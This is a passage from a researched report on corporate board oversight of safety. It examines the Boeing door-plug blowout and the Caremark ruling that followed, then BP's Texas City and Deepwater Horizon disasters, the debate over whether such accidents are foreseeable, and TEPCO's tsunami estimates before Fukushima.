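Most of this information concerned problems that managers had already identified or incidents that had already happened. Speak Up was the most likely way for directors to learn of a new problem, but they mostly heard about how the channel was performing. In December 2023, for example, the committee learned that employees had filed fewer reports than in 2022. That could mean there were fewer problems, or that employees trusted the channel less. After the accident, federal investigators interviewed production staff and found that few had ever used Speak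 Up. Most were comfortable taking a concern to their manager, but some doubted that a report would achieve anything or feared that it would count against them.

### How four bolts went missing

The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that could otherwise hold an exit door. Twelve stops along its sides keep cabin pressure from pushing it out. Mechanics open it by lifting it clear of the stops and tilting the top outward. Four bolts prevent it from lifting at any other time.

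All four bolts meant to secure the door plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Vibration and flexing moved the plug upward a fraction of an inch at a time until it cleared the stops. This took 154 flights, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB finds systemic failures with FAA, Boeing* (2025). The movement was too small for a pilot to notice easily on a walk around the aircraft. Michigan Public (2025) reported that investigators believed even one bolt could have prevented the accident.

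Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries. The rush of air pulled the shirt off a 15-year-old boy. Seats 26A and 26B, beside the hole, were empty because the two people who had checked in for them reached the airport late and took another flight.

The bolts were in place when the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, sent the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On September 1, 2023, Boeing workers recorded five faulty rivets next to the plug, and Spirit had to fix them. Five days later, a contractor for Spirit recorded that the rivets had been replaced. A Boeing inspector found that someone had only painted over them, and the contractor later said it was a mix-up with another aircraft. Spirit then argued that the rivets were acceptable, but Boeing disagreed. Replacing them meant opening the plug, which only Boeing staff were allowed to do.

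Meanwhile the aircraft kept moving down the production line. Boeing used an electronic log to follow up on delayed jobs, and staff raised this one to second-level managers on September 14 and to the level above on September 17. That evening someone noted in the log that if anything had to come off, "a removal needs to [be] written first". According to the next morning's entry, a mechanic was opening the door, but nobody had written the removal record.

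A removal record lists the steps for restoring a part that workers have disturbed, and it requires an inspector to check the result. Without one, the workers closing the door plug had no instructions to refit the bolts, and no inspector knew there was anything to check. Boeing's two safeguards against a missing bolt, the instructions and the inspection, were open to a common-cause failure because both depended on somebody starting the same record.

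The door team had 24 members. The member who usually opened plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors but was on leave on September 18 and 19. None of the team on duty when the plug was opened had ever opened one. Somebody closed the plug early in the evening of September 19, when no member of the team was at work. A photograph that employees texted each other at about 6:39 p.m. shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. On September 20 an inspector signed off the rivet job after checking the paperwork but not the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug. The NTSB never established who had opened or closed the plug, and Boeing kept its security video for only 30 days.

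### What people at Boeing already knew

Boeing's engineers knew what would happen to a door plug without bolts. The weak point was the assumption that workers would always start a record when they removed a part, which people in the company had known was unreliable for at least ten years.

Boeing's instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long and listed more cases where a record was unnecessary than where one was needed. Boeing substantively revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2020 to 2023, the company also sent employees 12 alerts about the process, including a reminder on July 24, 2023, eight weeks before the plug was opened. Internal auditors repeatedly found unauthorised removals. Between 2018 and 2023, 16 compliance cases with the FAA involved the instruction, nine of which Boeing had reported itself. In June 2023, Boeing began a formal risk review titled "Removals",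 but had not finished it when the aircraft left the factory.

The people using this instruction were also less experienced than before. A Boeing vice president told investigators that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen from about half to 25% or 30% over the previous decade. Boeing had cut jobs after the MAX crashes and during the pandemic, then hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing, and it did not assess the risks of that change.

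The FAA also missed the pattern. Its inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at the Renton factory in the year to September 2023, and none referred to the removal instruction, even though inspectors knew of the instruction's history.

This particular mistake seems to have been rare. After the accident, airlines checked the door plugs on the other MAX 9s and found the bolts in place on every aircraft they inspected. Boeing also searched its records back to 2018 and found 28 aircraft whose plugs had been opened or removed with the proper paperwork. The records search is weaker evidence because it could not find openings that nobody had recorded.

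### How close the board's information came

Directors heard about most of the conditions behind the accident, but not about the work on the door plug itself. The table compares what they were told with what happened in the factory, based on the accounts of Zurn and the NTSB. It also includes the reason Zurn later gave for finding no red flag.

| Topic | What directors were told | What happened at Renton | Why it was not a red flag |
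|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce | It was "new and inexperienced" | Nobody on duty had experience with door plugs | Ordinary business risk |
| Supplier defects and rework | Spirit's fuselages had flaws, and rework was up 2.4% since 2022 | Faulty rivets led workers to open the plug | Ordinary business risk |
| Removal records | The FAA had sent letters of investigation and compliance notices | Nobody wrote a record | No sign that directors knew what the notices concerned |
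| Stamping (certifying that a step is complete) | Violations had held steady from 2021 to 2023 | A contractor certified rivet work that had not been done | Managers were working on it |
| Debris, tools and unapproved parts | Controls were falling short | No known part in the accident | Unrelated to the accident |

Expecting the board to hear about the rivet job would be unrealistic. Renton was producing at least 30 aircraft a month, and managers discussed this job as an obstacle to finishing one of them. They escalated it to get access to the rivets, and the warning about paperwork was a single line in the log.

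The board could have detected the long record of failed corrections. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the deficiencies "should have been evident to Boeing and the FAA", the Washington Examiner reported. Even a director who did not know what a door plug was could have asked what the FAA's letters were about, or which procedures employees kept breaking after Boeing had supposedly fixed the problem. The removal instruction, with its 11 revisions and 12 alerts, would probably have been one of those procedures.

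Without having to ask, the directors learned from the 2023 compliance report that two years of new training, better tools and analysis of causes had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement" in stamping. Managers attributed much of this to confusion among employees, and reported that they had already greatly increased training and communication. The board could have hired outsiders to find out why the earlier efforts had failed. People studying why workers certified steps wrongly might well have found the problem with removals, though that is a guess. Such a study would have been a reasonable use of a committee that had expert members and met every six weeks.

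### After the blowout

The new committee reacted much faster than the old board had. After the Lion Air crash, the directors did not speak as a group for more than three weeks. The committee met within a day of the door-plug accident and twice more the following week, when it discussed the first inspection findings and whether they pointed to wider production problems. Some of its members planned to join a factory inspection, which took place on January 18. However, the directors faced an easier decision in 2024 because the FAA grounded 171 aircraft almost immediately.

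The FAA also began a special audit of Boeing's production. By March 4 it had identified 97 alleged violations, including several cases in which Boeing or Spirit had apparently failed to follow quality-control requirements. In under two months, inspectors had identified more alleged violations than routine audits at Renton had in the previous year, though the special audit had a wider scope. An audit committee that relies on the number of known violations should expect that number to depend heavily on how closely anyone has looked.

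The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and capped 737 MAX production at 38 aircraft a month until the agency was satisfied. Boeing revised the removal instruction again and allowed only people with extra training to start a removal record. It also stopped moving aircraft along the line with certain work unfinished unless someone had assessed the risk and planned for it. Boeing and Spirit designed a plug whose bolts hang from cords when a mechanic removes them. The plug also has extra catches that workers must engage before they can fit the wall panels. The new design depends less than the other changes on anyone remembering a procedure.

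### The duty of oversight

Stockholders sued again on the company's behalf, naming 25 current and former directors and officers. The board normally decides whether the company sues. To proceed without asking the board, the stockholders had to show that most of the directors could not judge the matter impartially because they themselves faced a substantial likelihood of liability.

Their main claim rested on the Caremark duty, named after a 1996 decision of the Delaware Court of Chancery. Directors breach this duty if they make no good-faith attempt to set up a system for informing them of legal violations and other central risks, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about a deadly listeria outbreak at the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, the Delaware Supreme Court described the duty as a "good faith effort to implement an oversight system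 and then monitor it".

Judges had usually dismissed Caremark claims at the first stage. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recounts that several survived in the two years after *Marchand*. One was the first Boeing case, in which stockholders could argue that the board had no system for monitoring airplane safety. The new plaintiffs could not argue this after the settlement, so they argued instead that the directors had ignored red flags. In Delaware law, a red flag is a warning that reaches directors, clearly signals illegality or coming serious harm to the company, and is closely related to the harm that follows.

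The stockholders spent 95 pages of their complaint on reports that they regarded as red flags. Zurn dismissed the case on August 13, 2026, calling the reports "yellow flags" at most. Directors breach the Caremark duty only if they know that they are failing to do their job, so even gross negligence is not enough. Zurn also distinguished business risk from legal risk. A court can rarely tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a business risk correctly, so it defers to them, but they have no discretion to knowingly let the company break the law.

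The stockholders also argued that the board had approved production targets that Boeing could not meet safely. Zurn replied that the targets were not themselves illegal and that managers had postponed them when problems arose. In April 2022, managers forecast 38 aircraft a month by the end of that year, but by December they had moved the date to mid-2023.

A board can satisfy the law even if it is badly wrong about where the danger lies, as long as it honestly tried to find out. The judge did not have to decide whether the committee was good at detecting failures.

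### Candour or paperwork

Law firms that advise companies welcomed the ruling. Wachtell Lipton (2026) called a properly documented good-faith effort "a bulwark against Caremark liability". They have a good argument. If stockholders could treat every frank report as proof of bad faith, managers would write fewer and vaguer reports, and directors would have a reason to prefer such reports. Zurn similarly warned that the plaintiffs' theory could turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". A board that wants to hear about failures missing from the official analysis needs people to feel free to put half-formed worries in writing.

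But the ruling also rewards boards for keeping good records, whatever happens in the factory. Debevoise noted that it helped Boeing to have recorded a diagnosis, a responsible person and a response for each risk. A company can do all of that without reducing violations, as happened with stamping. The treatment of removal records is more troubling, because the directors were protected partly by the lack of evidence that they knew what the FAA's letters were about. A director who had asked, learned the answer and done nothing would have been in more legal danger than one who never asked.

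Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, contrast the ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank. In that case, another Delaware judge accepted that several warnings could together amount to a red flag, even if each was too weak to count alone. The judge also treated the directors' 18-month delay in ending an illegal practice, apparently to plan how to replace the revenue, as possible evidence of bad faith. Nobody showed anything comparable at Boeing. Still, Zurn mostly considered Boeing's inexperienced workforce, rising rework and persistent record-keeping violations separately, although they look worse together.

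On balance, the ruling seems right to reject personal liability, which would be a harsh penalty for misjudging a long list of risks. Its effect on detection is mixed, because it makes it safer for managers to give directors bad news but gives directors little legal reason to find out more than managers tell them. At Boeing, the pressure for results came from the FAA, which could limit production until it saw improvement.

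### Evidence from many companies

Boeing's case alone cannot show whether safety committees work in general. A useful study would measure whether recalls, injuries or accidents change across many companies after their boards create a safety committee or appoint engineers. Such studies are hard to find. The closest is a study of medical products, *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, which tested the effect of having women on boards, not the effect of directors' technical expertise.

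Harvard Kennedy School's *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* examined 4,271 recalls between 2002 and 2013 by all 92 publicly traded medical product companies, whose boards ranged from no women to 45% women. It measured how long each company took to start a recall after learning of a defect. Friedman, in *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, reports that companies with women on the board announced the most serious recalls 28 days sooner than those with all-male boards. That is 35% sooner, which implies about 52 days rather than 80.

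Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* reports that with a 10% increase in women's representation, serious recalls began 16 days sooner and companies made 30% more recalls of the least dangerous kind. The researchers took the extra minor recalls as a sign that companies were hiding fewer problems. Summaries of the study differ on how many women a board needs to see these effects. INFORMS's *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions* (2021) reports that one was enough to affect minor recalls, but that serious recalls sped up only with at least two.

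These effects are large, and a month's delay matters when a faulty device can kill. But nobody assigned directors to companies at random. A company that appoints more women may also have a more careful chief executive or a stronger quality department, and either could speed up recalls. The number of recalls is also ambiguous, since it rises both when a company makes more defective products and when it becomes more honest about them. Recall times were counted from when a company learned of a defect, so they measure how quickly companies acted on known defects, not whether a board can help uncover one that nobody has reported.

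The effect of safety committees is also hard to measure because companies often create them after a disaster, as Boeing did. Comparing companies that have committees with those that don't could therefore make the committees look harmful. Comparing the same company before and after it creates one tends to make the committee look helpful, because an unusually bad period is usually followed by a better one whatever the board does. Researchers would need a comparison group of similar companies that had similar accidents but did not change their boards, and major accidents are too rare to provide many such companies.

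For now, the case for board safety committees rests mainly on judgement. *Newer consumer product industry CEOs more likely to issue recalls* (2021), an article about research by Kevin Mayo and colleagues, reports their advice that makers of consumer goods should set up board committees on product quality. Car, drug and medical device companies often have them, but the researchers found very few among the consumer companies they reviewed. They thought a committee could help directors oversee executives' recall decisions, but had not measured whether it does.

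## BP: injury rates, a board committee and the Deepwater Horizon blowout

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent, its vapour ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon.

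In the five years between, BP's directors received unusually detailed advice on overseeing such dangers, and they followed much of it. When the well blew out, a board safety committee was receiving regular reports on process safety. The blowout also involved a mechanical failure that several expert inquiries missed, so it is a good case for asking whether there are some failures no one could foresee.

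### What an injury rate can't show

Process safety means preventing leaks, fires, explosions and other releases of dangerous materials. Personal safety concerns accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as falls. Companies commonly measure personal safety by the number of injuries per 200,000 hours worked, roughly what 100 people work in a year.

A company can lower its injury rate with gloves, handrails and careful driving, but these don't stop a tower from overflowing. Major accidents are also too rare to show up reliably in a year's figures. Suppose a company has ten refineries, each with a 1% chance of a catastrophic explosion in any year. If poor maintenance raises the risk at each refinery to 5%, the company still has about a 60% chance of a year without an explosion (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), down from about 90%. Directors therefore learn very little about maintenance from a year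 without an explosion.

Process-safety indicators are meant to measure what injury rates miss. Lagging indicators count past fires and releases, while leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, track the condition of safeguards. For drilling, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) suggests measuring how often a well has a kick (an unplanned inflow of oil or gas), how quickly the crew responds, and what defects inspectors find in safety equipment. A director would learn much more from these measures than from an injury rate, but only about safeguards that somebody has thought to measure.

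### The Baker panel

After the Texas City explosion, BP's board set up an independent panel at the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (Department of Energy, 2007). James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the 11-member panel, which included Leveson, the engineer whose hazard-analysis method was used to find the missed cause at the fertiliser plant. The panel examined all five of BP's American refineries (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007) and found "material deficiencies" in their safety, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.

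BP had substantially reduced injuries before the explosion. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the panel said the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reports the panel's view that BP had not made process safety a core value across the five refineries.

The panel found that directors had monitored process safety using information from managers, and that there was a "substantial gulf" between how the company perceived its safety systems and how they actually performed. It said that managers were responsible for running those systems, but that the board had not made sure they were doing so. The panel compared the board with best practice and did not consider whether directors had broken the law.

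Boeing's directors had received little information about airplane safety before the MAX crashes. BP's problem was harder to notice. A falling injury rate is a real achievement, and a director could check every figure behind it without learning that it didn't measure the risk of a blowout.

### BP's committee before the blowout

The panel wanted an independent monitor to report to the board for five years. BP hired one of the panel's own members, Duane Wilson, to advise its directors on process safety. It then created a set of process-safety indicators called the Orange Book and reported them quarterly to the board's Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. BP also gave the committee a larger role in assessing health and safety risks and set up a senior internal group to manage operational risk.

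But BP did not follow the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's 2007 recommendation to appoint an outside director with experience of refineries and process safety. When the Macondo well blew out three years later, no independent director had that background, and no independent member of the committee had worked professionally in offshore drilling. The Chemical Safety Board thought that such a committee could come to rely entirely on a BP employee to tell it what the Orange Book omitted.

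The investigators only raised the possibility that an expert director would have helped. That is harder to judge because the committee already had expert advice from Wilson, but he was a member of a panel that had studied refineries, and the next disaster was on a drilling rig. Even at Texas City, the reforms had limited effect. US workplace safety inspectors returned in 2009 and recorded 439 violations that they classed as wilful, and BP later agreed to pay a $50.6 million penalty.

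BP's published figures still concentrated on injuries. Its 2009 annual report gave an injury rate of 0.34, down from 0.48 two years earlier. The only other indicators it presented as relevant to safety were oil spills and greenhouse gas emissions. The chief executive, Tony Hayward, also wrote that reported major incidents in refining had fallen by 90% since 2005, but he didn't give the number of incidents or their causes. The committee saw more than shareholders did, so the annual report is only indirect evidence of what directors knew. The Chemical Safety Board criticized BP more directly, saying that when the company reviewed its offshore projects it "focused on financial risks, not process safety risks" (Insurance Journal, 2012).

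Transocean, which owned and operated the rig, had the same problem. Safety, measured mainly by injuries and dropped objects, determined 20% of its bonuses. In 2009 it reported its best injury rate ever, although four employees had died in accidents on its rigs. It then announced bonuses for its "best year in safety" in 2010, the year of the blowout. The claim was correct under the company's formula, but its chief executive had to apologise.

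A 2008 presentation to the leaders of BP's Gulf drilling business proposed listing the safeguards against major accidents and assigning each one to BP or its contractor. BP did not do this, and investigators found no document showing that either company had divided up the safeguards this way at Macondo. If a director had asked who was responsible for checking each safeguard on a deepwater well, managers would have had no good answer and might have had to carry out the proposal.

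### How the blowout preventer failed

Drillers keep a well full of a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds back the oil and gas. On April 20 the crew was preparing to leave Macondo so that a production facility could take over later. They had pumped cement into the bottom of the well, and they misread a pressure test as showing that the cement had sealed it. They then began replacing the mud with seawater, which is lighter. Oil and gas started flowing into the well at about 8:51 p.m., and nearly an hour passed before the crew tried to shut it.

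By then they depended on the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed with the drill pipe running through the middle. It could close the well in three main ways:

- An annular preventer squeezes a rubber ring around the pipe.
- A pipe ram closes around the pipe from both sides.
- The blind shear ram cuts the pipe with two blades and seals the whole opening.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) gives this as the most likely sequence:

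1. At about 9:43 p.m. the crew closed an annular preventer, but it leaked.
2. At about 9:47 they closed at least one pipe ram, which stopped the flow.
3. Pressure rose inside the drill pipe. Above the closed ram, the pressure outside the pipe fell, because the fluid there was escaping upwards onto the rig.
4. The difference in pressure made the pipe buckle.
5. At about 9:49 gas that had already passed the preventer exploded on the rig. The explosion cut the preventer's power, communications and hydraulic supply, which triggered an automatic emergency system known as the deadman.
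6. The deadman closed the blind shear ram, but the pipe was no longer in the centre. The blades only partly cut it and could not close fully, and oil and gas flowed out through the damaged pipe.

In a perfectly straight pipe, internal pressure pushes equally in every direction, so the sideways forces cancel. But every real pipe has a slight bend, and the wall on the outside of the bend is a little longer, which gives the pressure more area to push on. When the pressure inside is much higher than outside, the extra force increases the bend until the pipe buckles. Engineers call this effect, combined with any force along the pipe, effective compression. At Macondo, the pipe ram closed as intended, but because of this effect, closing it probably caused the next safeguard to fail.

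Investigators had known since they recovered the preventer that the pipe was bent. Most had assumed it bent days into the spill, according to Fort Worth Business Press' *New report on BP oil spill points to faulty blowout preventer procedures*. The article also quotes the finding that a pipe could buckle even when a well is "apparently in a safe and stable condition". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thought it unlikely that the weight of equipment above had bent the pipe, but could not rule it out. The agency announced in *CSB Board Approves Final Report Finding Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failed* (2014) that the drilling industry was still largely unaware of the mechanism four years after the accident.

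The buckled pipe explains why the well kept feeding the fire and then leaked oil into the Gulf for nearly three months. It did not cause the explosion, which happened before the shear ram closed.

### Faults that a test would have found

The deadman had two control units, blue and yellow, so that either could close the shear ram if the other failed. Both had wiring faults. In the blue unit, missing or disconnected wires had probably drained the main battery and disabled the unit.

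In the yellow unit, the valve that controlled the shear ram had two electric coils, either of which could open it. Someone had wired them to work against each other, so the valve should have stayed shut when both were switched on. The investigators concluded that it probably opened only because a different battery had also run down, leaving one coil to act alone.

Neither unit could have passed the manufacturer's factory tests. In 2002, Transocean had told its staff to check rebuilt valves by switching on both coils together, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found no record that anyone had tested this one. The routine weekly tests closed the shear ram at low pressure, using a different valve from the one needed in an emergency. US rules did not require a test of the high-pressure valve or of the deadman. A study for the offshore regulator had warned in 2003 that there were "no means to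 verify functionality of the deadman system", so a fault would first become apparent when the system failed in an emergency.

Emails show that at least one senior Transocean supervisor also knew that the shear ram could not reliably cut the 6⅝-inch pipe used for most of the drilling at Macondo. The company planned to cut that pipe first with a second, stronger set of blades, but the deadman could not operate them. BP's own standard required a written risk assessment of any such limit, and investigators found none. The pipe in the preventer on the night of the blowout was narrower, so this weakness did not contribute to the accident.

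Transocean's 2003 hazard analysis of the rig included the failure of a component in the blowout preventer. It concluded that the controls were adequate but did not consider whether the ram was strong enough for the pipe. The entry would have reassured anyone reading the analysis, although nobody had checked that the emergency system worked.

Correct wiring would probably not have saved the well, because the blades would have hit the same buckled pipe. The wiring faults still show how little BP and Transocean knew about the condition of their last safeguard.

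### Could anyone have foreseen it?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan, and problems spread faster than operators can understand them. Faults that are harmless on their own can then combine into a disaster. A system with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts that could fail together and 166 million groups of three, far too many for analysts to study. Extra safeguards can make this worse because they add more parts that can interact.

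John Downer, who studies how engineers and regulators come to trust technology, takes the argument further in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that safety calculations rely on tests and theories that simplify the world, and that some of these will be wrong even though competent people had good reasons to believe them. His best-known example is a Boeing 737 that lost part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, when small cracks joined up in a way engineers had not expected. Even an honest, well-managed company would have some accidents like this. On this view, finding warnings afterwards proves little, because complex machines produce odd readings all the time and people can tell which ones mattered only after an accident.

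If Perrow and Downer are right, better questions from directors can prevent only some accidents. For the rest, the choice is whether to accept the risk or do without the technology. Perrow thought society should give up nuclear power.

Andrew Hopkins, another sociologist, replied that hardly any accidents fit this description. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Hopkins pointed out in 2001 that a valve had stuck open at a similar plant 18 months before the accident and that operators there had also misread what was happening, but the lesson had not reached Three Mile Island. He also traced the Texas City accident, in *Failure to Learn* (2008), and the Macondo accident, in *Disastrous Decisions* (2012), to warnings that people had received and misread.

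Hopkins also studied a visit to the Deepwater Horizon by four senior managers from BP and Transocean on the day of the blowout. They wanted to show their commitment to safety, and they asked about hazards such as slips and falls. They did not look closely at the pressure test, although the crew was struggling to interpret it during their visit. Being on site and asking about safety is therefore not enough if the questions are about the wrong hazards, even for people who know far more about drilling than most directors do.

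The buckled pipe is the best evidence for Downer's argument. Several expert inquiries examined the pipe after the accident without identifying the cause that the Chemical Safety Board later considered most likely, so it is hard to see how a director could have identified it beforehand. Perrow's argument fits the yellow control unit, where a flat battery made a badly wired valve work, and the pipe ram, which disabled the shear ram by closing successfully.

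Engineers already allowed for effective compression in pipelines, in the steel casing that lines wells, and in the riser, the large tube between a rig and the seabed. An engineering firm working for Transocean later proposed it as the explanation for the bent pipe, but Transocean did not use it in its own report. Nobody had applied the idea to drill pipe inside a blowout preventer before the blowout, so asking whether the same thing had happened elsewhere, which might have exposed the danger at Moerdijk, would probably not have revealed any earlier cases.

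Hopkins gives the better account of almost everything else. The crew misread a test and were slow to notice the oil and gas coming in, and neither BP nor Transocean had properly checked the emergency system. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that both companies had earlier near misses with useful lessons for Macondo. In one, in December 2009, the crew of a Transocean rig in the North Sea had also been replacing mud with seawater after a reassuring pressure test. In Corporate Board Member's *What Boards Should Learn From Deepwater Horizon*, a former manager of one of the Deepwater Horizon's sister rigs similarly says that wells had blown out before, though never in water that deep.

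The objection about hindsight has some merit when the warning sign was a single odd reading on a busy rig, but it is much weaker when the sign was a nearly identical incident four months earlier or an emergency system that nobody had tested.

Although the explosion was foreseeable, the way the last safeguard failed probably was not. BP's directors could have reduced the danger from the buckling without predicting it, because a crew that had read the pressure test correctly would not have needed the shear ram. The committee could have asked when anyone had last tested each emergency system in the way it would have to work in an emergency. An honest answer about the deadman would have alarmed even a director who knew nothing about drilling.

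### Boards in ten major accidents

The Health and Safety Executive wrote *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023) for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which wanted to know whether good corporate governance makes dangerous industries safer. The Executive first searched for existing research and found seven relevant papers, but none directly answered the question. Statistical studies of boards have not settled it either.

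They then examined official inquiries and other documents on ten disasters, comparing each with a British code of good practice for large private companies. The ten included Texas City, Deepwater Horizon, both Shuttle losses, the 737 MAX crashes and deaths in two English maternity services. They identified eight recurring problems. Several concern how information reaches directors: departments that don't share what they know, boards that want only good news, and contractors who fear losing business if they criticise a client. Others concern how directors use it, such as discounting expert advice that conflicts with production goals.

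Safety researchers often use the term "weak signals" for faint signs of trouble that are hard to notice at the time. The authors thought many of the signals in these cases had been "loud and clear", which supports Hopkins. They also describe earlier research on Buncefield, an English fuel depot that exploded in 2005. The site's official safety report described conditions as the company hoped they would be, and the board did not question it.

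The study's obvious weakness, which the authors largely acknowledge, is that it covers only organisations that had suffered disasters and that investigators had already searched for failings. Companies without accidents may have equally bad boards that nobody has investigated. The authors conclude that poor governance probably contributes to many major accidents, but nobody has yet shown that good governance prevents them. The study is also poorly suited to testing Downer's argument, because an inquiry into how people managed a risk will naturally find management failings, whether or not the physical cause was foreseeable.

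They recommend more scrutiny by outsiders, because they doubt that internal auditors and non-executive directors are always independent enough. The Baker panel shows what such scrutiny can find, but BP commissioned it only after 15 people had died, and limited its review to refineries.

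## Fukushima Daiichi: a tsunami estimate above the design height

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out nearly all of its backup power, and three reactors melted down over the next three days. More than 22,600 people were still evacuees in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

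The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), officially planned for a tsunami of 6.1 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres, and they explained this in person to an executive who joined the board that month. The warning reached a higher level of the company than any comparable warning at Boeing before the first MAX crash or at BP before the Macondo blowout.

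### How high a wave to plan for

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events, including the worst earthquake, storm or flood, that it must withstand without endangering the public. Engineers use these events to choose the height of its walls and the position of its pumps, and the regulator checks their work against the same events. For tsunamis, the design basis at Fukushima Daiichi was a single water height. If that height was too low, every safeguard that depended on it was inadequate, however well TEPCO had built it.

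Guidelines that Japan adopted in 2006 required protection even against extremely rare tsunamis if it was appropriate to expect them during a plant's life, according to the summary in the Supreme Court of Japan's *業務上過失致死傷被告事件* (2025), a ruling on TEPCO's executives. That condition was very open to interpretation.

The site was originally a bluff about 30 metres above the sea. As Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015), in *The Fukushima accident was preventable*, recount, TEPCO cut it down to 10 metres, which made it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater to the reactors, and put the buildings closer to bedrock. Units 1 to 4 stood at that level, and Units 5 and 6 stood 3 metres higher. TEPCO then revised its tsunami estimate several times, as National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) sets out:

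| Date | Basis | Height above the local reference level |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permits, 1966–72 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | New method from Japan's civil engineering society | 5.7 m |
| 2008, internal | A large earthquake in the trench off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on the site |
| 2008, internal | A model of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m |
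| 2009 | The 2002 method with new seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13 m at the shore, up to 15.5 m on the site |

TEPCO raised some of its seawater pumps after the official revision in 2002 and again after the one in 2009, which increased the estimate by only 40 centimetres. It did not change the plant in response to the internal estimates.

The 15.7-metre figure came from combining two 2002 publications. The civil engineering society's method starts with past earthquakes, varies their details in a simulation, and takes the highest resulting wave. It included no earthquake source in the trench off Fukushima, where no large earthquake was on record. A few months later, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that an earthquake like that of 1896, whose tsunami killed 22,000 people farther north, could happen anywhere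 along the trench. It estimated a chance of about 20% that one would occur somewhere in that long zone within 30 years. In 2008 an engineering company affiliated with TEPCO moved a model of the 1896 earthquake south to the waters off Fukushima and applied the society's method.

The calculation showed water up to 5.7 metres deep around Units 1 to 4, where the 2011 flood reached up to 5.5 metres. This agreement was partly luck, because the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one in the model. In the calculation, the sea directly in front of Units 1 to 4 stayed just below ground level and the water came in from the ends of the site, but in 2011 it came over the front as well. A wall built only where the calculation showed flooding might not have kept the real tsunami out.

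### What the executives heard

TEPCO's president, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and other senior executives met the nuclear division's managers about once a month. Staff called these meetings "imperial conferences". According to the Tokyo High Court's 2025 judgment in a shareholder lawsuit, published by Courts of Japan, the handout for the meeting on February 16, 2008, had up to 20 slides. One showed the estimated tsunami height increasing from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7, and possibly more after detailed study. The meeting notes record no discussion of that slide. The executives later denied that anyone had explained it to them. The court did not believe them, but it also rejected a manager's claim that the meeting had approved a plan to deal with the tsunami.

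The detailed estimate arrived that spring. On June 10 the company's civil engineers spent more than an hour and a half presenting it to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. The estimate surprised everyone who had not already seen it. The engineers proposed either a 10-metre wall on the 10-metre-high ground or a wall of about 3 metres combined with an offshore breakwater.

They were more sure that the regulator would make TEPCO plan for such a tsunami than that one would come. Experts who had worked on the 2002 assessment would review the plant's safety, and one engineer told Muto that the assessment gave no clear grounds for its conclusion but that the conclusion could not be ruled out scientifically. Their papers included a 2004 survey in which seismologists, on average, gave 60% weight to the view that these earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench and 40% to the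 view that they could not happen off Fukushima. Another page estimated, using a method still under development, that a tsunami would reach the higher ground at Unit 6 once in 100,000 to 1 million years.

Muto asked for more detail on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater, and ways to protect equipment. By early August, TEPCO planned to ask the civil engineering society to review the 2002 assessment, and to build defences if the review showed they were needed. Muto told the division's head, Ichiro Takekuro, that the calculation had produced a high water level but that parts of the assessment were unclear. TEPCO staff expected the society's review to take about three years. The company gave the 15.7-metre estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

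TEPCO's staff later gave the National Research Council three reasons for not acting at once. They had no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, neither the civil engineering society nor government agencies assumed a large tsunami source there, and they needed more evidence about the tsunami of 869. The company had looked for sand and mud left by that tsunami and found some north of the plant but none to the south. Synolakis and Kânoğlu quote a Japanese seismologist who replied that nobody should expect traces of flooding where there used to be a high cliff.

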